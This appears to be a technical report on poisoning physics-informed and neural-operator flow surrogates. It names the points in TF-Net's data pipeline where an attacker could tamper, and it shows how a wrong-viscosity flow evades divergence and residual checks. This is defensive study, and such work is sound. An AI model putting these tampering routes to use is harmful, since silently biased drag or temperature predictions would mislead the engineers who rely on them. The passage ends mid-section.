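# Data poisoning of physics-informed deep learning models for fluid-flow prediction

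## Flow surrogates, physics-informed training and data poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. This report covers attacks on neural networks that predict how a liquid or gas moves. Engineers and forecasters traditionally make such predictions with a solver, a numerical program that computes a flow from the equations of fluid motion. Solvers can be slow, so many groups now train a network, called a surrogate model, to predict the solver's output with far less computation. Physics-informed models also use the equations during training.

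An attacker who tampers with a flow surrogate's training could in principle make it mispredict the drag on a wing or the temperature in a cooling loop while it still passes its usual tests. Researchers have published few direct experiments on poisoned flow models, all recent and small, so much of what follows draws on research in neighbouring fields.

### The equations and the cost of turbulence

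The Navier-Stokes equations govern the motion of ordinary fluids. For a fluid that does not compress, such as water, or air at low speed, Wang, Sankaran and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Three-dimensional Turbulence with Physics-informed Neural Networks*, write them as

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, and p is the pressure. The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. Its first term, ∂u/∂t, is the rate at which velocity changes at a fixed point. The second, (u·∇)u, accounts for the flow carrying its own velocity along. This term multiplies the velocity by its own derivative, which makes the equation nonlinear and causes most of the difficulty. On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low, and (1/Re)∇²u is the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed between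 neighbouring layers. The second line is conservation of mass, which here means that as much fluid leaves any small volume as enters it.

The Reynolds number, Re, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. It equals UL/ν, where U is a typical speed, L is a typical length and ν is the kinematic viscosity. At low Re, friction damps disturbances and the flow stays smooth, while at high Re they grow and the flow becomes turbulent. Some papers give ν and others Re, but in scaled equations like those above, ν is 1/Re, so either value gives the other.

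Simulating turbulence takes a lot of computation because the flow is chaotic and contains eddies of many sizes. Large eddies break into smaller ones until viscosity absorbs their energy, and a direct numerical simulation has to resolve all of them. One standard test, the three-dimensional Taylor-Green vortex, starts as a smooth pattern of swirls and breaks down into turbulence. Wang and colleagues used a reference simulation of this vortex at a Reynolds number of only 1,600. It has 512 grid points along each side, or about 134 million points, and needs 10,000 time steps to cover the period they studied. Large-eddy simulation needs less computation because it replaces the smallest eddies with a simplified model, but it is less accurate.

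### Three ways to build a surrogate

The most direct method is to run a solver many times and train a network on the results. Each training example pairs an input aᵢ, such as an initial velocity field, with the solver's output uᵢ. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average mismatch small:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(aᵢ; θ) − uᵢ‖²

Turbulent Flow Net, a convolutional network examined in the next section, belongs to this group. These networks usually work only on the grid they were trained on, and any physics they contain comes from the training examples.

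The common measure of error for all surrogates is the relative L2 error, ‖û − u‖ / ‖u‖, where û is the predicted field, u is the reference field, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all grid points. A value of 0.08 means the error field is 8% as large as the flow. Because the measure pools the whole field, a large local error can have little effect on it. If the fluid moves at about the same speed everywhere, and the prediction is off by that full speed at one grid point in a thousand but exact elsewhere, the relative L2 error is only about 3%, the square root of 0.001.

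A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, can do without solver output altogether. It takes a position and a time as input and returns the velocity and pressure there. Since the network is a smooth function of its coordinates, software can differentiate it exactly and put the derivatives into the Navier-Stokes equations. What is left over is the residual:

R = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − (1/Re)∇²u

along with ∇·u from the second equation. Where both are zero, the equations hold. Wang and colleagues train their networks on a loss with three terms:

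L(θ) = L_ic(θ) + L_bc(θ) + L_pde(θ)

The first term is the squared mismatch between the network at time zero and the prescribed starting flow. The second is the squared mismatch with the boundary conditions, for example that fluid touching a wall does not move. The third is the squared residual, averaged over points that the training program draws at random from the interior. In practice the three terms conflict, and Wang and colleagues reweight them during training so that none dominates.

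Many engineering uses of PINNs add measurements to the training. A review of PINNs for flows with few sensors by El Hassan, Mjalled and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning in Fluid Dynamics*, gives the combined loss as the physics loss plus α times a data loss, the squared difference between predicted and observed velocity and pressure. The network fails to fit the measurements if α is too small, and violates the equations to reproduce them if α is too large. α would therefore also control how far tampered measurements can move predictions away from the physics. An attacker can also leave the data alone and change Re (or ν), a constant in the equation term that someone has to supply. This is parameter poisoning, which has its own section below.

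For some years, PINNs were poor substitutes for a solver. In *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations*, a PINN needed about 32 hours of training to match the accuracy that a finite-difference solver reached in under 20 seconds on a two-dimensional Taylor-Green vortex. It failed outright on flow past a cylinder, where it predicted a steady wake instead of one that sheds vortices from alternate sides. A steady wake can also satisfy the equations, but in a real flow the slightest disturbance destroys it. The result was early evidence that a small residual does not prove a flow is correct.

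Wang and colleagues have since far exceeded this limit. Their PINNs simulated two-dimensional turbulence at a Reynolds number of one million and the three-dimensional Taylor-Green vortex at 1,600, without training data. They used a deeper network design, a different optimiser and a training scheme that fits early times before late ones. Their vortex simulation was about as accurate as one from a high-order finite-difference solver with 256 grid points per side. They also simulated turbulent channel flow, starting from a snapshot of a direct numerical simulation. This recovered the average velocity profile and most of the turbulence statistics, but slightly underestimated the energy in the fluctuations. The method still requires more computation than conventional solvers and is less accurate than the best of them.

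A PINN of this sort represents one flow, so it must be retrained for each new starting condition. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants thousands of predictions. Neural operators avoid this retraining by learning to map a whole input field to a whole output field. Once trained, they can handle any new input of the same general type in a single pass.

The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, introduced. A small network first expands the input at each grid point into a longer list of numbers, giving a field v. Each of four layers then updates v by the rule

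v_new = σ( Wv + F⁻¹(R·Fv) )

The Fourier transform F splits v into waves of different lengths. The layer keeps only the longest waves (12 per dimension were enough in all their tests), multiplies them by learned weights R (not the residual above), and transforms back. It then adds a local term Wv and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. A final small network turns the result into the predicted flow. Because the learned weights apply to waves rather than grid points, the model can run on finer grids than it trained on. On a 256 by 256 grid, a prediction took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the solver. The relative error was below 1% at a viscosity of 0.001 and 8% at a viscosity of 0.0001, where the flow is more turbulent. The model needs only data and no knowledge of the equations, which Li and colleagues consider an advantage. This also helps an attacker who can access the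 data, because the model learns everything it knows about viscosity from the examples.

DeepONet, the other main kind, has two parts. As *Physics-Informed Deep Neural Operator Networks* (2022) describes them, a branch network reads the input field at a fixed set of sensor points, and a trunk network reads the place and time at which the user wants an answer. The prediction is a weighted sum:

G(v)(x) = Σₖ bₖ(v) tₖ(x)

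*A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) interprets the trunk outputs tₖ as a learned set of basic shapes and the branch outputs bₖ as the coefficients used to combine them. Every field a DeepONet can output is therefore a combination of its trunk functions, as *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) points out. Training determines both the shapes and how they are combined, so altered training examples could affect either.

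The three methods overlap. For instance, developers can add the residual to an operator's training loss to make a physics-informed neural operator, which learns from both data and equations.

### Rollout and the growth of errors

Many surrogates for time-dependent flows predict only a short step ahead. To forecast further, the user feeds the prediction back in as the next input and repeats, a procedure called rollout. Each step then inherits the errors of all the steps before it. If a single step adds an error of at most ε, and the model stretches any existing error by a factor of at most λ, the error after n steps is at most

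ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹)

After 20 steps, the bound is 20ε for λ = 1 and about 57ε for λ = 1.1. Chaotic flows amplify small differences, and a surrogate that reproduced such a flow perfectly would do the same. PINNs that cover a long period in separate time windows, like those of Wang and colleagues, have a similar problem because each window starts from the final state of the previous one.

In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) trained FNO, a DeepONet-style model and a convolutional operator on five families of equations, with 50 separate copies of each combination, or 750 models in all. Shikhman then compared each model's error on ordinary test data with its worst error under changes such as a parameter outside the training range, a different grid, a noisy input or a longer rollout. On the Navier-Stokes equations, parameter changes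 and input noise degraded accuracy mildly, but all three designs deteriorated substantially over long rollouts, because small errors travel with the flow and re-enter the nonlinear term at the next step.

In the study, FNO had the lowest clean error, meaning the error on untampered test inputs, for all five families. Yet on the Poisson equation, which describes smooth steady fields, it was the least robust of the three models to input noise and changes of grid. The convolutional operator had the highest clean error but was the most stable. If low clean error is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere even for models that nobody has attacked, it is weaker still for a model that someone has deliberately trained to pass the clean test. However, the Navier-Stokes models were trained on only 128 examples on a 64 by 64 grid, and larger training sets might narrow the gap.

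### Data poisoning as a two-level problem

The modern study of poisoning begins with Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Earlier attacks existed, against spam filters and the like, but Biggio and colleagues turned the choice of poisoned data into an optimisation problem against a widely used classifier. In the notation of a later survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, slightly simplified, the problem has two levels:

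choose δ to maximise E(V, θ(δ))

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P(δ), θ)

The second line describes the victim, who holds clean data D and, unknowingly, poisoned data P(δ), and trains the model in the normal way by minimising the loss L on both. The first line describes the attacker, who chooses the alteration δ, within a size limit, so that the trained model has a large error E on a set of clean examples V. The attacker never touches the model and influences it only through the victim's own training, which works as designed.

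The problem is hard because the attacker has to predict how training will respond. Biggio and colleagues could do this because the solution of a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, shifts smoothly as one training point moves. They copied an image of a handwritten digit and gave it the wrong label, then repeatedly computed which change to its pixels would raise the error fastest, made a small change in that direction, and retrained. In the runs they showed, adding one such image to a training set of 100 raised the classifier's error from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the wrong label alone caused.

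Those figures do not apply to large neural networks. The classifier was linear, and the attacker knew the complete training set, which was tiny. The two-level problem takes far more computation to solve for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear whether such attacks could seriously degrade deep networks in practice, because the versions that worked required the attacker to alter a large share of the training data.

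Flow prediction is a regression task, since the model outputs numbers rather than categories, and poisoning of regression models has been studied less than poisoning of classifiers. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning for linear regression, and used health care, loan and property data. Two years later, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that most research still dealt with classification, although regression is used to set drug doses and control power supplies. The poisoning formula needs little change for regression, because mean squared error can replace classification error. However, a flow model may have to predict millions of numbers at once, rather than a single value such as a house price.

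### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and evasion

The standard vocabulary comes from the current edition of AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea et al., March 2025). Newer research still builds on the report, which sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker must control.

Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall, as in the formula above. In a flow surrogate, it would raise the error on most flows. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals such an attack because it does so much damage. A laboratory that keeps a trustworthy test set should notice the higher error.

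Targeted poisoning spoils the model's answers for a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. For example, a surrogate might be accurate for every wing shape except those in one family. Cinà and colleagues express this kind of attack by changing the attacker's goal to minimising the sum of the error on clean examples and the error on the chosen inputs measured against the false answers the attacker wants. NIST describes targeted poisoning attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

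A backdoor makes the model give a false answer when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any input. In the classic image version, the attacker adds a small patch to some training pictures and changes their labels to a chosen one, and the trained network then assigns that label to any picture with the patch. Triggers can also be faint and spread over the whole image, like the invisible sinusoidal signal that Cinà and colleagues mention. A signal of that kind would naturally suit a velocity field. The attacker needs access to the training data and to the input at the time of use, and according to NIST no other attack in the literature needs both.

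In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and makes a small change to a trained model's input that produces a large error in its output. Evasion exploits a weakness that arose without the attacker's involvement, whereas a backdoor is a weakness the attacker planted. Evidence about one is therefore of little use for judging the other, and much of the published work on attacks against physical and weather models concerns evasion.

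Attackers also differ in how they reach the training process. Cinà and colleagues distinguish a victim who trains from scratch on outside data, one who downloads a trained model and adapts it, and one who outsources the training entirely. All three are plausible in fluid dynamics, where groups share simulation data sets and trained models, and rent computing. Outsourced training gives the attacker the most freedom, because the client never sees the data actually used and can judge the model only by testing it. Attacks also vary by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about either. Researchers often assume the white-box case to find the worst possible outcome, so a success there does not show that an outsider could do the same. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*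 (2026) observes in its account of earlier benchmarks that results also depend heavily on the training procedure and the architecture.

### How flow prediction differs from image classification

Most of this research concerns pictures, and flow models depart from it in ways that cut in both directions.

A flow surrogate outputs continuous fields, so a poisoned prediction is wrong by some amount in some region, and whether the error matters depends on what the user does with the prediction. A 2% shift in velocity may be harmless in a visualisation but serious in an estimate of drag. It may also be smaller than the surrogate's ordinary error, in which case the relative L2 error would give no cause for suspicion. An attacker can therefore aim for a small bias in a quantity that matters. This has no real equivalent in image classification, where each label is either right or wrong and an experimenter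 can count the failures.

Defenders have a great advantage when training data comes from a solver, because they can often recompute the correct answer. They can rerun the solver from the stored input and compare the results, whereas someone has to look at a photograph to check whether it shows a stop sign. Reruns also help against clean-label poisoning, a common attack on image models in which the attacker slightly changes a picture but keeps its true label. If an attacker slightly changes an initial flow but keeps the stored result, the two no longer match, and a rerun will reveal the mismatch whenever it exceeds the solver's numerical error. However, while reruns take seconds for the two-dimensional flows of Li and colleagues, they take enormous resources for a turbulent flow on 134 million grid points. They also require the right settings and physical constants, which an attacker may have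 changed in the records too. Measurements can't be checked this way, because a solver can't reproduce what a sensor recorded. NIST cites attacks on industrial-plant detectors that operators regularly retrain on the plant's own sensor readings.

A second way to check a prediction, which needs no reference answer, is to put the predicted velocity and pressure into the Navier-Stokes equations and compute the residual. No comparable check exists for photographs. A crude attack that adds noise to the training fields, or pastes in a piece of another flow, would probably produce predictions that visibly violate the equations.

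A more careful attacker would choose false answers that are themselves valid flows. Suppose that a poisoned surrogate returns a flow that obeys the equations exactly, but for a wrong Reynolds number Re′. Putting that flow into the equations with the right value, Re, leaves a residual of

(1/Re′ − 1/Re)∇²u

For Re = 1,600 and Re′ = 800, a twofold error in viscosity, the factor in front is 0.0006, so the residual is tiny wherever the velocity varies smoothly. It is larger among the finest eddies, but surrogates are often least accurate there, and even an unpoisoned model leaves some residual. The mass-conservation equation, ∇·u = 0, does not contain the Reynolds number, so a check based on it alone would not detect the error. If the person running the check has also received the wrong value of Re, the full residual is zero as well. A test against the laws of physics may therefore not be enough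 to expose a poisoned flow model.

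## Turbulent Flow Net and the limits of a mass-conservation check

For some flow models, mass conservation is the only physical law in the training loss. An early example is Turbulent Flow Net, or TF-Net, which Wang, Kashinath and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind the turbulence PINNs above, introduced in *Towards physics-informed deep learning for turbulent flow prediction*. TF-Net is now mainly of historical interest. Later designs make mass conservation exact, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do for neural operators in *Project and Generate*. But TF-Net's developers published their data, code and tests, so readers can trace each step from the solver to the trained model and see where someone could interfere. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a poisoning experiment on TF-Net, so any account of how it would respond to altered data is an inference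 from its design.

### How TF-Net works

TF-Net borrows from conventional turbulence simulation. Large-eddy simulation separates large motions from small ones by smoothing over space, and Reynolds-averaged methods do so by averaging over time. Hybrid methods do both, and TF-Net follows them. It takes a velocity field w, smooths it with a spatial filter S, and then takes a weighted average of the last n smoothed snapshots, with weights T:

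w* = S ∗ w

w̄ = (1/n) Σₛ T(s) w*(s)

This gives a slowly changing mean flow w̄, larger eddies w̃ = w* − w̄, and a remainder w′ = w − w*, which contains mostly the smallest eddies. The three always add up to w.

Conventional programs fix these filters in advance, but in TF-Net they are small trainable layers. S is a single 5 by 5 convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours, and T is a learned weight for each snapshot. The boundaries between scales therefore depend on the training data, so altered data could in principle also move them.

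TF-Net uses three encoders of the same design, each of which compresses one part of the flow. A shared decoder adds up their outputs and builds the velocity field for the next time step. For longer forecasts, TF-Net feeds its predictions back in as input. During training it predicts several steps in a row (four worked best) and learns from the accumulated error. To check the design, Wang, Kashinath and colleagues switched off two encoders at a time and found that each remaining one produced motion at a different scale.

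An optional version of the model adds a penalty on divergence to the usual prediction error:

L = prediction error + λ‖∇·w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The viscosity does not appear anywhere in this loss, and neither does the heat conductivity or the buoyancy of warm fluid. TF-Net has to pick up their effects from the training examples.

### The convection data and the reported tests

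The data describe two-dimensional Rayleigh-Bénard convection, in which a fluid layer is hotter at the bottom than at the top, so warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. The Rayleigh number, which compares the driving force of buoyancy with the damping effects of viscosity and heat conduction, is 2.5 × 10⁸, high enough for turbulence. The Prandtl number, the ratio of kinematic viscosity to thermal diffusivity, is 0.71, close to that of air. Wang, Kashinath and colleagues took 1,500 snapshots of this flow, each 1,792 by 256 points, and used the model to predict up to 60 steps ahead.

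TF-Net was compared with six other networks on four measures. Root mean square error is the typical difference from the solver's velocity at each point. Mean absolute divergence measures how much a prediction violates mass conservation. Turbulence kinetic energy measures the strength of the fluctuations, and the energy spectrum shows how that energy is divided between large and small eddies. Compared with the best of the other networks, TF-Net had an 11.1% lower root mean square error, its divergence was 64.2% closer to that of the solver's output, and its energy spectrum was 30.1% better.

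The measures sometimes gave different results. TF-Net looked much like two competing models on maps of turbulence kinetic energy, and only the spectrum showed that it was clearly closer to the solver. The divergence penalty made no difference to the spectrum. It lowered both the divergence and the prediction error, but too strong a penalty smoothed away the small eddies and raised the error again, so a developer who wants more protection can't simply keep increasing the penalty's weight, λ.

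### Where someone could alter the data

The simulation data came from Dragos Bogdan Chirila, who was not an author of the paper. Chirila's solver used the lattice Boltzmann method, which follows the movement and collisions of notional groups of particles instead of solving the Navier-Stokes equations directly. An attacker at this stage would change the viscosity before the run, which requires an account on the computer that runs the solver or permission to edit its configuration files, but no knowledge of machine learning. Every snapshot would then be a valid solution for a fluid with the wrong viscosity, and rerunning the solver with the same settings would produce the same snapshots.

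Physical constants can also be misreported by accident. The poster by Wang, Kashinath and colleagues gives 2.5 × 10⁸ as the Reynolds number, but this is the Rayleigh number. A Reynolds number based on the speed of freely rising fluid would be the square root of the ratio of the Rayleigh number to the Prandtl number, or about 19,000. The paper also reports a second data set, with a Rayleigh number of 10⁵ in the text and 10,000 in a caption. Nothing suggests that these errors affected the training data, but a laboratory that rebuilt the simulation using a wrong value would get a different flow.

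The solver's output goes into a single file. The project's instructions, in a 2025 copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, describe 2,000 velocity fields, or about 1.8 billion numbers. Anyone with write access to the storage could change them, including laboratory members, administrators and anyone who has stolen one of their passwords. Write access alone is enough for crude changes, such as making the whole flow 5% weaker. Substituting a valid flow at a different viscosity takes a second simulation, unless the archive already contains one. *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators* (Liu and Liang, 2026) studies archives that already contain such flows, where the attacker only has to link inputs to the wrong stored outputs. It lists several points at which data can lose their connection to the right physical constant, such as when a laboratory combines runs, reuses cached results or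 passes a data set to someone else.

Users then download the file. At this stage an attacker would need control of the hosting account, or the ability to change the link in the project's instructions or in one of other people's copies of the project. An earlier copy of the *Turbulent Flow Net* instructions points to a different host, so the file has moved at least once. Neither copy gives a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does, so a new user has no simple way to confirm that the file is the one behind the paper. The paper used 1,500 snapshots, presumably a subset of the file's 2,000, so the sizes don't match either.

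Public catalogues may not help users trace a dataset's origin. The German National Library of Science and Technology hosts an entry called *Turbulent Flow Dataset* (2024), whose description matches the TF-Net data, including the number and size of the images. But the entry credits Marten Lienen and colleagues, whose own project, *From Zero to Turbulence*, concerns three-dimensional flows from a different solver, OpenFOAM. This looks like an innocent indexing error, but a user who followed the entry to its source would find the wrong simulation.

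Next, a preprocessing script cuts each snapshot into seven squares of 256 by 256 points and reduces each square to 64 by 64. It then slides a window along the snapshots to produce 9,870 overlapping sequences, split into 6,000 for training, 1,700 for validation and 2,170 for testing. To poison the data at this stage, an attacker would need to get a change to the script accepted or have write access to the folder of processed samples. The original file would stay intact, so its checksum would still match.

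Because the sequences overlap, a small change to the data can also affect many of them. According to the poster, each sequence is 90 snapshots long, and the totals are consistent with a window that advances one snapshot at a time (7 × 1,410 = 9,870). If so, altering one snapshot, or about 0.07% of them, would affect up to 90 of the 1,410 sequences from each square, or about 6%, though only one frame in each sequence would change. A poison fraction for a model like this therefore means little unless it specifies whether it counts snapshots or sequences.

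Finally, whoever runs the training can swap samples as the program loads them, switch off the divergence penalty or hand over a different trained network. They need access to the training machine or account but don't have to change any stored files.

Poisoning is harder to detect when it happens in the simulation, because the training, validation and test sequences all come from it. If someone alters the viscosity in the solver, all three sets change, and TF-Net would learn the wrong flow but still score as well as before on its test set. If an attacker can change only the training sequences, the test set stays correct, and a large enough error would show up in the test results.

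### A wrong flow that conserves mass exactly

The two-dimensional Taylor-Green vortex, a grid of eddies that rotate in alternate directions, shows exactly what a divergence check misses. Viscosity slows the eddies without changing their shape, and the flow has an exact solution, so *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations* describes it as a standard benchmark for verifying flow solvers. As given in *The Navier-Stokes equations in periodic domains* (2018), for a fluid of density 1, the velocity w = (u, v) and pressure p are:

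u = cos x sin y exp(−2νt)

v = −sin x cos y exp(−2νt)

p = −¼ (cos 2x + cos 2y) exp(−4νt)

The viscosity ν affects only the rate of decay. Suppose an attacker changes ν from 0.01 to 0.02. At t = 10, the velocity should be exp(−0.2) = 0.819 of its starting value, but in the altered simulation it is exp(−0.4) = 0.670. The flow is about 18% too slow everywhere, so the relative L2 error in velocity is about 18%. The kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the velocity, is 33% too low.

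The two parts of the divergence are

∂u/∂x = −sin x sin y exp(−2νt)

∂v/∂y = sin x sin y exp(−2νt)

and they cancel at every point and every time, whatever the value of ν. The wrong flow conserves mass as perfectly as the right one. A divergence penalty would add nothing to the loss, so it would not discourage a network from learning the wrong flow.

Enforcing mass conservation exactly does not help either. Li, Zhang and colleagues do this with the Leray projection, which replaces a predicted field with the nearest field with zero divergence. The projection splits the field into waves, as an FNO does, and removes the part of each wave's velocity that points along the direction in which the wave varies. The wrong vortex has no such part, so the projection would return it unchanged.

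Testing conservation of momentum requires a value for the viscosity. Let ν_data be the value in the simulation that produced the flow, and ν_test the value in the check. The residual is

R = ∂w/∂t + (w·∇)w + ∇p − ν_test ∇²w

The terms are easy to work out for this vortex:

- The time derivative is −2ν_data w, because the velocity decays at the rate 2ν_data.
- In the x direction, the nonlinear term is −½ sin 2x exp(−4ν_data t) and the pressure term is the same with a plus sign, so they cancel. They also cancel in the y direction.
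- Differentiating a sine or cosine twice only reverses its sign, so ∇²w = −2w and the viscous term contributes +2ν_test w.

What remains is

R = 2(ν_test − ν_data) w

A momentum check that uses a viscosity of 0.02 gives a residual of zero, so the altered flow passes. With the intended viscosity of 0.01, the residual is −0.02w, or 2% of the velocity at every point. The check can therefore expose the change only if the person running it gets the viscosity from a source the attacker has not compromised.

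Even then the signal is weak. The residual is only 2% of the velocity while the velocity is 18% wrong, because the residual measures an error in the rate of change, which builds up over ten units of time. At t = 10 the residual peaks at about 0.013, compared with 0.22 for the nonlinear term. An unpoisoned surrogate that gets the nonlinear term wrong by several percent could easily hide a residual this small. Short time steps also make the error hard to detect. In a model that advances 0.1 units at a time, the wrong viscosity makes the flow only 0.2% too weak in each step, which a one-step accuracy test would probably miss, but the error reaches 18% after 100 steps of rollout.

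An attacker who can alter only some of the examples would cause a smaller error of the same kind. If a network is trained to minimise squared error and the data contain two different answers for the same input, its best prediction is their average. If 30% of the examples have the wrong viscosity and the input does not show which, the predicted factor at t = 10 is 0.7 × 0.819 + 0.3 × 0.670 = 0.774, about 5% too low. The averaged flow still has zero divergence, because any average of mass-conserving flows also conserves mass.

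For this vortex, a defender could also calculate the viscosity from the decay. Over ten time units, the altered velocity falls to exp(−0.4) of its starting value, which gives ν = 0.4 / (2 × 10) = 0.02, twice the intended value. *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems* (2025) uses PINNs for a similar task, inferring the unknown viscosity of a Taylor-Green vortex. Turbulent convection has no such simple formula because buoyancy keeps adding energy to the flow.

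### Which tests would notice

The table below shows the test results for a model that reproduces the altered vortex perfectly. The first four rows follow the measures in the TF-Net paper, but with total kinetic energy in place of the energy of the fluctuations. Wang, Kashinath and colleagues did not test momentum conservation and listed it as a constraint to add in future work.

| Test at t = 10 | Reference data from the altered simulation | Reference data from a trusted simulation |
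|---|---|---|
| Velocity error | None | 18% |
| Divergence | Zero | Zero |
| Kinetic energy | Matches | 33% too low |
| Energy spectrum | Matches | Right shape, 33% too low |
| Momentum residual with ν = 0.02 | Zero | Zero |
| Momentum residual with ν = 0.01 | −0.02w | −0.02w |

The velocity error is enough to reveal the problem if trustworthy reference data are available; otherwise, only the momentum check at the intended viscosity reveals it.

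A divergence check can still catch some careless tampering, such as adding noise, pasting in patches or rescaling u but not v. But weakening the whole flow by 5% or putting the snapshots in the wrong order leaves the divergence at zero.

Divergence also does not reliably separate altered models from sound ones. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained PINNs with the wrong Reynolds number on flow in a box with a moving lid. The altered networks had higher divergence than the correct ones in tests at Reynolds numbers of 100 and 150, but lower divergence at 400 and 800, where a threshold on divergence would have favoured the wrong models. Untampered models can also violate mass conservation. In *Learning Incompressible 3D Flows from Sparse Samples* (2026), an FNO and a DeepONet produced flows with clearly non-zero divergence. Projecting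 their outputs reduced the divergence to exactly zero, but their errors were still 2.1 and 3.6 times that of the paper's own model.

The energy spectrum is more informative for turbulence than for a single vortex. Extra viscosity weakens small eddies the most, so it should lower the fine-scale end of the spectrum. McShannon and Dietrich found that the ratio of fine-scale to large-scale energy in an altered network was 6.9 times that in the correct one, although average kinetic energy differed by only about 1%. However, noticing such a difference requires having the correct spectrum. TF-Net's reduction from 256 to 64 points per side also discards the finest eddies, where the effect of a wrong viscosity would probably be clearest.

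A momentum check on the TF-Net data faces a more basic obstacle, because the file contains only velocities, without pressure or temperature. Taking the curl of the momentum equation removes the pressure and gives an equation for the local rotation of the fluid, which has the same 2% residual for the Taylor-Green vortex. But in convection, horizontal temperature differences also make the fluid rotate, so the check needs either the solver's temperature fields or a new simulation at the intended Rayleigh and Prandtl numbers. A new simulation would also supply a trusted energy spectrum, and it should be feasible, since TF-Net is only about twice as fast as the solver, according to the poster.

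## Whether physics terms protect against noisy or faulty training data

Most faulty training data is accidental. Sensors drift, files lose precision and solvers run on grids that are too coarse. In a 2018 American Physical Society abstract, *The dangers of inadvertently poisoned training sets in physics applications*, Fang and Katzgraber warned that such "inadvertent poisoning" can strongly affect a model's predictions. Their examples were spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, but the worry applies equally to flow models. A physics term in the training loss might limit the damage, since bad data often violates the governing equations. In practice it works well against some kinds of error and hardly at all against others.

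### Corrupted data without a physics term

FNOs normally learn from examples alone, so they are a useful baseline. In the 2023 workshop paper *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neural Network-based Partial Differential Equation Solvers*, Gu, Dighamber and colleagues trained FNOs on corrupted data and tested them on clean data. They used four problems: the two-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations, Burgers' equation (a simplified version without pressure), Darcy flow (flow through a porous material), and Maxwell's equations for light in optical devices.

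Gaussian noise, an independent random number added at each grid point, changed the training data by 2–30%. Test errors rose on all three flow problems. For Burgers' equation, even a little noise raised the error well above the roughly 0.2% measured with clean data. For Navier-Stokes, the error was already about 15% with clean data and stayed between about 15% and 21% with noise. The optical model's test error barely changed, which Gu and colleagues attribute to regularisation, a set of training techniques that discourage a network from memorising its examples. Rounding the data to fewer bits changed it by 4–8% and had almost no effect on any model as long as more than 6 bits remained.

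Gu and colleagues also tested downsampling, in which they shrank each field and then enlarged it again, blurring fine detail. Downsampling the Navier-Stokes data threefold changed it by 4–8% and made the trained model slightly more accurate, apparently because smoother data is easier to learn. Downsampling badly distorted the short waves in the optical data, and this time regularisation did not restore the model's accuracy. They explain that independent noise adds scatter without shifting the average, whereas downsampling errors are correlated between neighbouring points and bias the whole data set. In slides for the workshop, Gu and colleagues (2023) left a comparison with physics-informed models to future work.

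A network can average out some noise without being given any equations. *Multi-stage neural operator learning with application for convolutions* (2026) trained a neural operator on solutions with independent Gaussian noise of between a millionth and a tenth of their size. The operator's test error stayed below the noise level in every case.

Coarse solvers produce errors that do not average out in this way. A simple upwind scheme, which estimates each derivative from the upstream neighbour, behaves as if the fluid had extra viscosity, up to half the flow speed times the grid spacing. At a speed of 1, with 64 grid points per unit of length, that is about 0.008, compared with a viscosity of 0.01 for the vortex in the previous section. Networks do not always copy such errors in full. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) found that a network trained only on a coarse solver's output can be more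 accurate than that solver, judged against a finer simulation. But this depends on the equation, the solver's errors, the network design and the length of the forecast, so a laboratory can't rely on it.

### Why an equation term removes random noise

Noise violates the equations because it varies sharply from point to point, and the equations contain derivatives. Suppose measurements lie 0.05 apart and carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The usual estimate of a second derivative from three neighbouring points is

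(e₋ − 2e₀ + e₊) / h²

where e₋, e₀ and e₊ are the errors at the three points and h is the spacing. For this noise its typical size is √6 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 98. With a viscosity of 0.1, a network that reproduced the noise would have a viscous term wrong by about 10. A smooth error of similar size, 0.1 sin x, has a second derivative of at most 0.1 and changes the viscous term by at most 0.01. The equation term therefore penalises the noise far more heavily and pushes the network towards a smooth field that runs through the middle of the measurements.

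The equations also leave less for the data to determine. Take an extreme case in which they fix the shape of the flow, φ, and leave only its strength, A, unknown. Each measurement is then yᵢ = Aφ(xᵢ) + eᵢ, and the least-squares estimate of the strength is

Â = A + Σφ(xᵢ)eᵢ / Σφ(xᵢ)²

When the noise is independent, the positive and negative terms in the upper sum largely cancel. For 10,000 measurements of a sine wave with A = 1 and the same noise of 0.1, the estimate is typically wrong by only 0.0014, or 0.14%.

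### PINNs on noisy flow measurements

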